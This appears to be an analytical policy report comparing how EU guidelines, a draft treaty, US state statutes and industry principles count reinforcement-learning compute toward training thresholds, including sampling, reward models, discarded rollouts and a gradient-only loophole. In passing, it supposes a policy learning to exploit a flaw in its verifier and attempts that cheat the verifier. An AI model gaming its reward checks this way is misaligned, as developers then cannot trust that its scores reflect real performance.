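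By contrast, the narrower definition, which covers compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", probably leads to something close to a gradient-only count for the 10²³ criterion. Sampling supplies the material for an update but plays no part in calculating it, and the European Commission mentions data generation only when explaining the cumulative total. But the quoted phrase has no settled meaning. Erben and colleagues recommend almost the same words as the starting point for *cumulative* compute, with specific exclusions to follow. They also warn that self-play relies heavily on inference-style computation, so they were aware that the boundary between training and inference was blurring.

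Providers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public data. That reason fits text that a provider finds on the web, but not rollouts that it generated itself. However, the Commission did not limit the exemption to other people's data, so a developer that published its rollouts could argue that they no longer count.

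Whether the draft treaty counts these operations depends on how much of reinforcement learning belongs to the "process that optimizes" the parameters. The reference to self-play favours a broad reading, because a system that learns by self-play produces its own training games, and a count without them would omit much of what the definition covers. Scher and colleagues also base FLOP on the number of mathematical operations "done", with no exception for forward passes. The case for a narrower reading is that generating rollouts changes no parameters, and that the treaty permits inference on existing models while it bans large-scale training.

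The draft mentions "data generation" in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, but not in its definition of a training run. A government accused of a violation could argue that the drafters would have put it in both if they had wanted it counted. The broad reading, which counts sampling, still seems better because the definition of a training run names reinforcement learning as a whole, and sampling is an inseparable part of that. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website defines a training run in the same words, so it doesn't settle the question.

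Another provision suggests that the drafters had pre-training in mind. Before any run above 10²² FLOP begins, the country responsible must give the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A reinforcement-learning developer can hand over the questions and the grading code at that point, but most of the text that the policy will learn from doesn't exist yet. The FLOP estimate is also uncertain, because the developer has to guess how long the attempts will be and how many it will discard. Scher and colleagues based the limits on operations because they are "relatively easy to define and measure", but this is much more true of pre-training than of reinforcement learning.

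The American statutes are somewhat clearer. New York's total includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers sampling, since no update can happen without it. But the statute doesn't define reinforcement learning and has no rule on discarded samples. It also refers to integer operations, presumably to cover models trained in integer formats, though a literal reading would include ordinary programs running in a coding sandbox. Those programs use too few operations for this to matter much.

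Only one of the two sets of principles, from Casper and colleagues, gives a usable answer. They count the creation and curation of data as development, so they would presumably count every rollout, kept or discarded. The Frontier Model Forum has no principle on generated data, but it recommends not counting discarded versions and branches of a model, because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". A developer could try the same argument for rejected rollouts, but the principle concerns abandoned models, and the Commission rejects that reasoning for data in its example of the 100 samples.

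### Scoring and auxiliary models

The European Commission explicitly says that providers need not count the compute used to train auxiliary models "such as value functions or reward models". For a PPO run whose critic is as large as its policy, this excludes half of the operations spent on updates from the count.

The exemption applies even where the auxiliary model "coincides with the concerned model". Some developers build the value function into the policy, so that the two share most of their weights. Updating the shared weights trains an auxiliary model, which a provider may leave out of the count, but it also contributes directly to updating the policy, which a provider must include. The annex doesn't specify which rule prevails.

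The exemption covers only the training of reward models, verifiers and judge models, so it leaves open whether to count the compute used to run them. The general rule suggests that running them counts, because their scores determine what the policy learns. The treatment of distillation supports this by analogy. A provider may leave out the compute used to train a parent model, but the parent's outputs are synthetic data, so generating them counts if they stay private.

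The example of the 100 samples is weak evidence against counting the compute used to rank samples. The Commission counts only the compute used to generate them, although something had to rank them to find the best ten. That may just be a simplification, since a simple rule could have ranked them with almost no compute. The developers of *Thomson*, who followed the guidelines, did include the GPUs that ran their judge models. In the worked run, including judge models would more than double a count that already includes sampling.

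Under the draft treaty, training a reward model is a separate training run because it optimises the parameters of an AI. A reward model built from a model that predates the treaty would therefore have its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. Nothing in Articles II and IV adds its compute to the policy's total. Scoring calls raise the same question as sampling, but the case for including them is weaker, because self-play at least uses the model being trained, whereas a judge can be a finished model that another company owns and runs on its own chips.

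In the California and New York statutes, "computing for" reinforcement learning could plausibly include both the scoring calls and the training of a reward model. But the statutes measure the computing power used to train the frontier model, and a reward model is a different model, so a narrower reading is also defensible.

The Frontier Model Forum counts models as one only if a developer trained them together, at least in part. It gives a chat model and a safety filter that were never trained jointly as an example of two separate models. By that test, the policy's compute total would include a value function trained jointly with the policy but not a separately trained reward model. The Commission would leave out both. But the Forum was describing products made of several models, and its members may not have intended the test to apply to training aids.

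Casper and colleagues propose the broadest count. A developer that trains its own reward model would count the compute used to train and run it. If it buys judging as a service and can't find out how much compute the supplier used, it would estimate the amount from what it knows of the system and the market price of compute. Existing open resources are exempt, so a developer that downloads an open-weight judge would count the compute used to run the judge but not to train it. To stop developers from releasing a component just to avoid counting it, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released in, for example, the previous six months.

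They also exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. A reward model for harmlessness might qualify. The developer would have to justify the claim in an auditable report and show that the work had no side effect on capabilities. This would be difficult to show if the same reinforcement-learning stage also trained the model to be helpful.

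### Repeated, diagnostic and abandoned work

The Commission's guidelines and the Forum's principles both let developers leave out recomputation that only saves memory, so an update with full recomputation counts as 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8. Casper and colleagues object to this exclusion as one of several that would let developers leave large parts of the computation uncounted. The treaty refers to operations "done", which suggests that recomputation counts under it.

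The exclusion probably doesn't apply to the separate forward pass that some systems run to get the policy's token probabilities, or to the pass through a reference model. Systems run those passes to supply numbers for the update, so the Commission's general rule should cover them.

Providers may also leave out "purely diagnostic processes" such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The benchmark tests run during INTELLECT-3's training would fit this description. It is less clear whether the 890,000 attempts by smaller models that its developers used to estimate problem difficulty would qualify, because the results could shape what the policy trained on. Casper and colleagues include testing in their definition of development, so they would count both unless the work's only purpose was to reduce risk.

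The texts differ most on abandoned branches. The Frontier Model Forum excludes them, and Casper and colleagues criticise it for that. Their own principle doesn't clearly cover these branches, since an abandoned branch is not obviously "upstream" of the final system, but their criticism shows that they want them included.

The European Commission counts compute spent on discarded samples but exempts compute that improved a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as failed experiments in synthetic data generation. This distinction can be hard to apply in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy learns to exploit a flaw in its verifier, and the developer returns to a copy of the model saved 500 updates earlier, fixes the verifier and continues. Those 500 updates left nothing in the final weights, but the developer learned about the flaw from them. If that lesson was their only contribution,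 the updates and their rollouts are exempt. An auditor could answer that the updates were part of the same run, which would have kept the flaw without them.

The draft treaty may be the strictest on counting discarded training. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", meaning repeated training with different settings to find the best ones. On a plain reading, a developer that tries fifty settings and keeps one has carried out a single run, and the compute used for all fifty counts toward its total.

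The Commission seems to have changed its mind about distillation. Casper and colleagues compared their principles with a draft of the guidelines and welcomed the draft's support for counting the teacher models used in distillation. The final version, from July 2025, exempts the training of those models, so their comparison needs checking against that text.

### The Commission's formula and its error margin

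The annex has a hardware-based and an architecture-based formula. The hardware-based one is standard, but the architecture-based one comes with an explanation and an equation that don't match. In words, the total is the number of full passes multiplied by the operations in each, where a full pass is a forward and a backward pass together. The equation reads:

C = number of forward passes made during training × number of operations per full pass

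In pre-training the two agree, since every forward pass has a backward pass. A rollout has only the forward pass. The equation charges it 6 FLOP per parameter per token when it used 2, which is three times too much. The explanation in words charges it nothing. Applied to sampling and updates in the worked run, they give these totals:

| Method | Everything kept | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full passes only, as in the explanation | 3.84 × 10²² | 0.96 × 10²² |
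| All forward passes at the full-pass rate, as in the equation | 7.68 × 10²² | 4.80 × 10²² |
| Sampling at 2 and updates at 6 | 5.12 × 10²² | 2.24 × 10²² |

The mismatch looks like an oversight. Providers don't have to use either version, because the European Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They can count sampling at 2 operations per parameter per token and updates at 6. For this run they would have to, because if every rollout is kept, the correct total is a third above the lower figure and a third below the higher one, which puts both just outside the margin.

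The annex also gives the shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens for large dense models. According to a footnote, attention is negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Practically any language model meets that condition. The 40-billion-parameter policy considered earlier exceeds the threshold several million times over at 100,000 tokens, yet attention would add about 60% to its operations. The condition was probably meant to use the model's width instead of its parameter count. The policy would then fail, because its width of 8,192 is slightly below one twelfth of 100,000.

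The 30% margin is a fraction of the figure the provider reports. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, so its estimate could be acceptable even if it had crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. Two providers with identical runs could report figures that differ by a factor of almost 1.9. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

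The margin is wide enough that a provider could leave out a whole stream of compute and stay within it. If reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of a model's compute, and sampling a quarter of that, then leaving out sampling lowers the total by 5%. The general rule doesn't support using an allowance for uncertainty to deliberately omit known compute, but the reported figure alone would not reveal the omission. The Frontier Model Forum sets a tighter tolerance, accepting approximations if together they change the total by less than 5%.

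The Forum's hardware method is much cruder, however, because it multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation. For sampling and updates in the worked run, this gives 3.84 × 10²³ FLOP, 7.5 times the number of operations performed. The Forum does describe the method as a first check and the architecture-based count as more precise.

### The texts compared

"Probably" marks an inference from the wording, and "unclear" means the wording supports more than one answer. The Commission's column uses the cumulative definition.

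| Operation | European Commission | Scher and colleagues | California and New York | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates to the policy | counted | counted | counted | probably counted | counted |
| Rollouts used in training | probably counted, unless public | probably counted | probably counted | unclear | probably counted |
| Discarded rollouts | probably counted, unless public | unclear | unclear | unclear | probably counted |
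| Running reward models, verifiers and judge models | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | probably counted |
| Training reward models | not counted | probably a separate run | unclear | probably not counted | probably counted |
| Training value functions | not counted, but unclear if weights are shared | unclear | unclear | probably counted if trained jointly | probably counted |
| Recalculating results to save memory | not counted | probably counted | unclear | not counted | counted |
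| Evaluations | not counted | probably not counted | unclear | unclear | counted, unless only to reduce risk |
| Abandoned branches | not counted if only humans learnt from them | counted in large hyperparameter searches, otherwise unclear | unclear | not counted | counted |

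## What a count of gradient updates alone leaves out

If a cap counts only gradient updates, sampling uses up none of a developer's allowance, so developers have a reason to generate many attempts and train on a few. How much this matters depends on how much a model gains from generating samples it never trains on. In experiments, sampling four times as much as the developer trains on has clearly helped, and ratios up to sixteen have worked. Larger ratios are easy to calculate but much less tested, at least for language models.

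### The case for counting only updates

Only gradient updates change the model's weights. However long a developer generates rollouts, the policy stays the same until an update, so a gradient-only count measures the operations that directly produce the new model.

Counting only gradient updates also treats rollouts like other training data. Nobody counts the work that went into writing the web pages used in pre-training, so one could argue that the work of producing rollouts shouldn't count either.

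The comparison is weak in one respect. People wrote those pages for other purposes, whereas a developer can produce as many rollouts as it wants by using more compute, which the cap is meant to limit.

A count of gradient updates alone is easy to define, and updates are easier to check than sampling. The calculation uses the policy's size, the number of tokens it trained on and the number of passes. Rule-writers don't have to decide how to treat discarded attempts or text reprocessed after an interruption. They also avoid reclassifying ordinary inference as training after the fact. If a company serves a model to customers for months and then trains on some of the conversations, rule-writers using a broader count have to decide whether generating those conversations was training and, if so, whether the unused ones count as well.

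Rule-writers have good reason not to count ordinary inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that existing compute thresholds regulate dangerous objects, "not dangerous uses of objects". If a threshold included the compute that customers use, a model's status would depend on what people did with it. Rollouts are different because a developer generates them before the model is finished, and they help determine its final weights. Counting them therefore still regulates the model, not its use.

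Leaving out sampling matters because developers choose what proportion of the compute it takes. If that proportion were fixed, a rule-writer could count only the updates and lower the limit to compensate. For example, if sampling always took a third as many operations as the updates, the limit could be set a quarter lower.

### More sampling under the same count

Let P be the number of active parameters in the policy and T the number of tokens that the developer trains on, in a single pass. If the developer samples k tokens for every token it trains on, the usual 2 operations per parameter for sampling and 6 for updates give a total of:

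sampling + updates = 2kPT + 6PT = (2k + 6)PT

| Tokens sampled per token trained on (k) | Sampling | Updates | Total | Share in the gradient-only count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2PT | 6PT | 8PT | 75% |
| 4 | 8PT | 6PT | 14PT | 43% |
| 10 | 20PT | 6PT | 26PT | 23% |
| 16 | 32PT | 6PT | 38PT | 16% |
| 100 | 200PT | 6PT | 206PT | 3% |

The gradient-only count is 6PT in every row.

The draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. A developer whose updates take 9 × 10²² FLOP is under that limit if only gradient updates count. If the developer generated 100 tokens for every token it trained on, generation would take another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be about 31 times the post-training limit and three times the treaty's limit for a complete training run. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 5% utilisation, the sampling would take about 17 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips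 for ten weeks, which is expensive but affordable for a large developer.

Developers already discard attempts for ordinary technical reasons. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The model ended up better when they left out groups of attempts that had all succeeded or all failed, and also when they stopped using problems it already solved at least 90% of the time. The first change lowers the gradient-only count because fewer attempts enter the updates, but it doesn't reduce sampling.

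### What the extra sampling buys

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) tested this substitution most directly in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. Their method generates a large group of attempts at each problem, scores them all and trains on a subset. They tried it on maths and chemistry questions with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

In one experiment with grade-school maths problems, the ordinary and new methods both trained on 16 attempts per problem, but the ordinary method generated only those 16 while the new one generated 64. Across all the set-ups tested, the new method reached the ordinary method's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast, and often went on to exceed it.

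Those times allow a rough estimate of the compute. Both methods trained on 16 attempts per problem at each step, but the new one generated four times as many, so its steps must have taken at least as long. To finish 1.7 times as fast, it must have needed at most 59% as many steps. If attempts were about equally long, a gradient-only count would show compute falling by at least 41%. But by the formula above, each step took 14 units of compute, compared with 8 for the ordinary method, so the total with sampling was at most about 3% higher. (These runs trained only a small set of added weights, so updates took less compute than the formula assumes and the total may have risen more.) The developer had mostly moved the work into sampling, which a gradient-only count leaves out.

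In two larger experiments, which trained all the model's weights, both methods generated 512 attempts per problem. The ordinary method trained on all 512, while the new one trained on 128 and again gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 times. A gradient-only count would show each step of the new method using a quarter as much compute, even though both methods did the same sampling.

With 16 attempts kept, results were best when the group had about 64 attempts and got worse beyond 128. But Xu and colleagues measured accuracy against time on a single GPU, and part of the decline came from slower generation once the GPU's memory filled up. A developer under a gradient-only cap would care about accuracy per update and could buy more chips for sampling, so the best group size for that developer is probably larger, though the experiments don't show by how much. The number of attempts kept could fall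 a long way before results suffered. Xu and colleagues consider keeping 4 of 64 attempts, the sixteenfold case in the table, workable when resources are short.

Which attempts the developer keeps also matters. Keeping only the highest-scoring attempts (best-of-n selection) did worse than keeping a mixture of the highest and lowest, because training requires failures as well as successes. A developer that sampled ten times as much and trained only on the best tenth would therefore use the extra compute poorly.

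Hard problems give the clearest reason to sample heavily, because the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts with no successes. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is 15% in a group of 16, 72% in a group of 128 and 99% in a group of 512. A developer could sample 512 attempts, find about five correct ones and train on those plus eleven failures. A count of gradient updates alone would then include about 9% of the operations.

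But larger groups don't always have this effect on the count. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. It tested groups of 16 and groups of 512 separately, and discarded any group in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

| | Starting model | Groups of 16 | Groups of 512 | Groups of 512, longer run |
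|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts sampled (millions) | – | 10.4 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| Attempts trained on (millions) | – | 4.4 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| Maths score | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Code score | 52.0 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The larger groups scored only about half a point to a point higher for similar amounts of sampling. They also raised the kept fraction from 41% to 62%, because a group of 512 is less likely to contain only successes or only failures. Liu and colleagues therefore trained on 60% more attempts while sampling 8% more. If the attempts were similar in length, a gradient-only count would have risen faster than sampling. A developer can exploit a gradient-only count only by discarding individual attempts within a group, as Xu and colleagues did.

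In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where larger groups stop helping. They spent about 120,000 chip-hours training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and measured compute by the number of attempts sampled. The best group size grew with the compute budget and then levelled off. On easier problems it levelled off at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, it levelled off at 256.

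On harder problems the best group size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 gave worse final results. This seems to conflict with the argument that hard problems benefit from heavy sampling. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use much of a fixed budget on problems the policy still can't solve. More frequent updates on partly solved problems would raise the average faster. Training with larger groups did increase the share of hard problems solved at least once in four tries. With a fixed sampling budget, a developer has to choose between large groups and frequent updates. A gradient-only cap doesn't limit sampling, so a developer could have both until it ran out of money or time.

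Khatri and colleagues got essentially the same results when they varied group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of attempts per step fixed. Taken together, the studies suggest that a developer who samples a few times as much can probably get the same model with about half the counted compute, and perhaps much less on hard problems. None of them shows that sampling a hundred times as much would be worthwhile.

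### How much capability reinforcement learning adds

The loophole matters because reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal. DeepSeek's run is the best-documented evidence of this. Its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no training on worked examples between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the improvement came from reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

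R1-Zero improved mainly at the kind of reasoning that its rewards covered. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in *Nature*, gives results for each stage of the wider project. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the finished R1, but only 46.6% on an instruction-following test, where R1 scored 83.3%.

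OpenAI's o1 shows a similar pattern, with the uncertainties already described. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, Epoch AI reports 50% for GPT-4o and 95% for o1-high. In an OpenAI chart that Ord reproduces, o1's accuracy on AIME rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, with the compute used to think about each question. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor.

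Khatri and colleagues studied the shape of this curve more carefully, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. They developed a training recipe called ScaleRL and ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They held back 1,000 problems from training, measured the pass rate on those as training went on, and fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run.

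In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, a run achieves 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Increasing compute to ten times C_mid adds only five more percentage points. Extra compute therefore helps most in the middle of the curve and very little near the end.

The ceiling isn't fixed, however. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts and larger batches also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So a developer that reaches a plateau may be able to improve its model further by changing its method, and a rule-writer shouldn't treat the plateau as a limit.

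Many runs may never reach the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it usually appears at far more compute than most developers can afford. Before the plateau, a simpler formula also fits, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. Both formulas fitted the data closely and reliably predicted maths results at up to twice the compute, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. If the simpler formula holds over the range that a cap covers, a second tenfold increase in compute improves the score as much as the first, but takes ten times as much additional compute.

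This is one reason to think that returns per operation are poor, as Toby Ord argues in a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that matching the improvement from 100 times as much thinking per question takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Another reason is that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas pre-training gives the model something to learn from every token. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it less than a megabyte of information about which answers were correct.

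But that megabyte helped raise its AIME score by 62 percentage points. The first small amount of compute can bring very large returns even when each further tenfold increase brings poor ones. Even a small amount of uncounted compute can therefore matter to a cap, although the poor marginal returns make the hundredfold substitution less attractive.

### Was R1-Zero's training a fifth of its pre-training?

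The size of those early returns depends on how much compute R1-Zero's training took. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* put it at one fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. Epoch AI wrote the article soon after the model's release, before DeepSeek published its batch size.

The estimate assumed 8,000 updates, each using 64 attempts at each of 1,024 questions, or 65,536 attempts in total. It also assumed that attempts averaged 4,000 tokens and used 8 FLOP per parameter per token, including an allowance for the model's unusually compute-heavy attention. With 37 billion active parameters, that gave 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training. The batch size was the biggest source of uncertainty, according to the article.

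By DeepSeek's later figures, the run used 5.3 million attempts, about a hundredth of the 524 million that Epoch AI assumed. With its other assumptions unchanged, the calculation becomes:

(5.3 × 10⁶ attempts) × (4,000 tokens) × (3.7 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 0.2% of pre-training compute. An average of 10,000 tokens per attempt would raise it to about 0.5%.

The published chip-hours support the lower figure. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 H800 chip-hours. Epoch AI puts that chip's peak speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the run could have used at most 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The original estimate would require 113% utilisation, which is impossible. The revised range implies 1 to 3%, which is low but similar to what the generating chips achieved in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

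Khatri and colleagues also write that the run used 3.75% of pre-training compute, but this is a ratio of chip-hours (100,000 to 2.66 million). The share of operations was much smaller because the chips were used far less efficiently than in pre-training. The same run therefore has three figures, which are 20% from an outdated assumption, 3.75% of the chip time, and between 0.2 and 0.5% of the operations. Only the last is in the unit a cap uses. The correction also casts doubt on Erben and colleagues' estimate that post-training took roughly 20% of DeepSeek-R1's budget, unless the later stages were several times larger than this one.

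The correction makes the gain per operation look much larger than Epoch AI thought. It also raises a problem for rules that ignore small amounts of further training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its former 10²⁶ threshold only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They chose that level because older evidence showed an average improvement of only about 2% from fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute. R1-Zero's training would have been far below that level.

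For this run, though, it makes little difference whether the count includes sampling or only gradient updates. DeepSeek does not describe discarding any attempts, so the updates would account for at least half of the operations even with the extra attention computation included. On either count, the run is far below the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, and it may be below 10²² FLOP, where the treaty begins to require monitoring.

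### Self-play as the extreme case

In game-playing systems, the balance can shift far towards generation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. As Ord explains, each round began with a network that could suggest moves and estimate who was winning. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games. Before each move, a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network suggested by itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices directly, and the improved network played the next round.

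Suppose the search calls the network 1,000 times for each move, and the developer trains once on each resulting position. By the usual formula, generating a position takes 2,000 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so a count of gradient updates alone would include 0.3% of the total. Training on each position several times would raise that share, but it would still be tiny.

According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Only about one chip in eighty was training the network, though the two kinds of chip differ in speed, so this isn't the ratio of operations. The first-generation chips were designed only for inference, so someone looking at the hardware alone might wrongly conclude that they had nothing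 to do with training.

The current language-model training runs that are reported in enough detail are far from this extreme. Liu and colleagues kept 41 to 62% of their attempts, and DeepSeek apparently kept all of them. Go also has exact rules that let a program search through possible moves and find out who wins, while many language tasks have no equivalent.

The same approach could still work for tasks with reliable verifiers. A developer could give a model much more compute per problem, keep the solutions that pass, and train the next model to produce them directly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In maths and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times as much reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They warn that these figures come from experiments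 not designed to measure the trade-off.

Ord suggests a similar rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude of inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times as much pre-training. Both estimates concern a model that uses the extra inference when it answers. If a developer could train all of that improvement into the weights, a gradient-only count would miss almost all of the compute responsible. Training probably captures only part of it, and Ord notes that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, so these estimates are better read as an optimistic bound on the gain from the loophole.

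### When the omission is small and when it is decisive

Leaving out sampling makes little difference when the developer trains on nearly everything it samples, or when a single cap covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning and pre-training dominates. For example, if reinforcement learning updates make up 5% of a run's gradient-only count and the developer trains on everything it samples, adding the sampling raises the total by 1.7%, which is well within the error of most estimates.

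For the same run, the omission grows as the developer discards more samples. If it samples ten times as much as it trains on, counting the sampling adds 17% to the declared total. If it samples a hundred times as much, counting the sampling adds 167%, which makes the true figure more than two and a half times the declared one. The updates are still only a twentieth of the declared figure, so a small declared share of reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the omission is small.

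The omission is most serious under a separate limit on post-training, such as the draft treaty's 10²³ FLOP for existing models. Pre-training doesn't count toward such a limit, so the uncounted compute is a larger share of the total. Heavy sampling is also most useful here, because the developer starts with a capable model that can already solve some hard problems given enough attempts. If only gradient updates counted, a run that used the whole allowance would take 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP at four attempts sampled for each one kept, a ratio Xu and colleagues found effective, and 6.3 × 10²³ at sixteen to one.

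The fraction of rollouts that developers keep for training today is also a poor guide to what they would do under a limit on updates alone. They now pay for both sampling and updates, and choose the mix that trains the best model for the money. If the limit were binding, a developer that wanted a better model could legally increase only the sampling.

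## Deciding which sampled attempts to count

Rule-writers who decide to count sampling must also decide which attempts to count. Developers throw many attempts away, and some of the model-written text they train on comes from stronger models, suppliers, customers or old tests. It is better to count every attempt that a developer generates for a run, including those it discards. Counting only the attempts it trains on would be simplest, but would do little to close the loophole in a gradient-only count. Text from other sources needs further rules.

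### Two tests for inclusion

An attempt counts under a text test if its tokens enter a gradient update to the model, and under a contribution test if generating it helped determine the model's final weights.

The text test would suit auditors, who would only need to count the tokens in the training data. But it omits the compute used to generate rejected attempts. If the policy generates its own attempts and trains once on the ones that are kept, the test's total is always four thirds of the gradient-only count, however many others the developer rejects. In the worked run, where a quarter of the tokens are kept, the test gives 1.28 × 10²² FLOP, while sampling and updates took 2.24 × 10²².

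The contribution test needs a limit, because almost everything a developer does affects the final weights, including experiments from which its engineers learned only which settings work. A workable version counts an attempt if the developer trained the model on it, or used it or its score to choose the model's training data. This includes rejected attempts, but not attempts that only gave engineers general lessons.

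The two tests can give very different totals, as AlphaGo Zero shows. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on the result about 10¹¹, some 540 times less. The lines of play that the search explored and rejected never became training examples, so a strict text test would leave out nearly all of this compute. Erben and colleagues count it because the search depended on the current state of the model. Yet their annex also lets developers exclude operations whose outputs never enter a gradient computation, which seems to exempt rejected rollouts. It's hard to see why a language model's rejected attempts should be exempt if rejected lines of play in Go are counted.

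| Case | Does the text enter an update? | Did generating it help determine the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rejected after scoring | no | yes |
| Group dropped because all scores were equal | no | disputed |
| Abandoned run | no | only if the developer used its results to choose the final model or its data |
| Text from a stronger model | yes | yes |
| Bought or published text | yes | yes |
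| Customer conversation used for training | yes | yes |
| Evaluation attempts reused for training | yes | yes |
| Attempts used to train several models | yes, in each | yes, in each |

The two tests give different answers only for attempts that leave no text in the training data. When an attempt does leave text, neither test determines how much of the compute used to produce it should count, or how many times to count it.

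### Rejected and uninformative attempts

Suppose a developer samples 64 attempts at each problem and trains on 16. The argument for counting all 64 is that the developer couldn't have picked the 16 without generating the rest. The European Commission (2025) counts a whole batch of samples for the same reason when only the best are kept. No update used the other 48, but leaving them out reopens the loophole. The only risk in counting them is that someone mistakenly adds the kept tokens to a total that already includes them.

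Groups in which every attempt gets the same score are a less clear case, because all their advantages are zero. With the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, such a group still moves the weights slightly towards the reference model, but the policy learns nothing about the task from it. If the developer drops the group, the weights may end up the same as if nobody had generated it.

Even so, exempting these groups would be a mistake. The exemption would be large. Liu and colleagues, using groups of 16, dropped 58% of their attempts for this reason. Uninformative attempts can also affect later training. When Khatri and colleagues retired problems that the policy had mastered, for example, these attempts helped determine which problems it trained on next. A developer could also run small trial groups to find problems of the right difficulty, then leave most of the trials out of the count as uninformative.

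If rejected attempts count, a developer that checks its data and discards the bad parts declares more compute than one that trains on the same amount of unchecked text. The difference comes from generating extra attempts to replace the rejected ones, so the rule doesn't penalize filtering itself. A rejected token adds 2 FLOP per parameter and a kept one adds 8, so a developer that rejects an attempt without replacing it lowers its total. Filtering questions before sampling lowers it even more.

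The objection has some force when a developer replaces the attempts it rejects. Each replaced token then adds 10 FLOP per parameter instead of 8, which could make the developer slightly more reluctant to reject attempts that cheated the verifier. A slightly higher limit would address this better than an exemption, because a rule can't easily distinguish attempts rejected for safety from those rejected for quality.

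Erben and colleagues correctly conclude that no consistent relationship exists between samples and compute, because one kept sample may have come from ten attempts or a hundred. This is a problem for data that someone else produced, but a developer running its own sampler doesn't need such a relationship, because it can record every token generated.

### Abandoned runs

Rule-writers could leave out abandoned runs, count all of them, or count only those that affected the final model. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving them out, because such experiments do more to advance the field than to improve any one model. Casper and colleagues want to count them, because developers often train several versions and keep the best.

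A count of all research compute might be four to ten times as large as a count of final training runs alone. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, and research probably uses chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the ratio in FLOP would be lower. Much of that research also serves several models, so the developer would have to guess how to divide it among them or count it in full for each.

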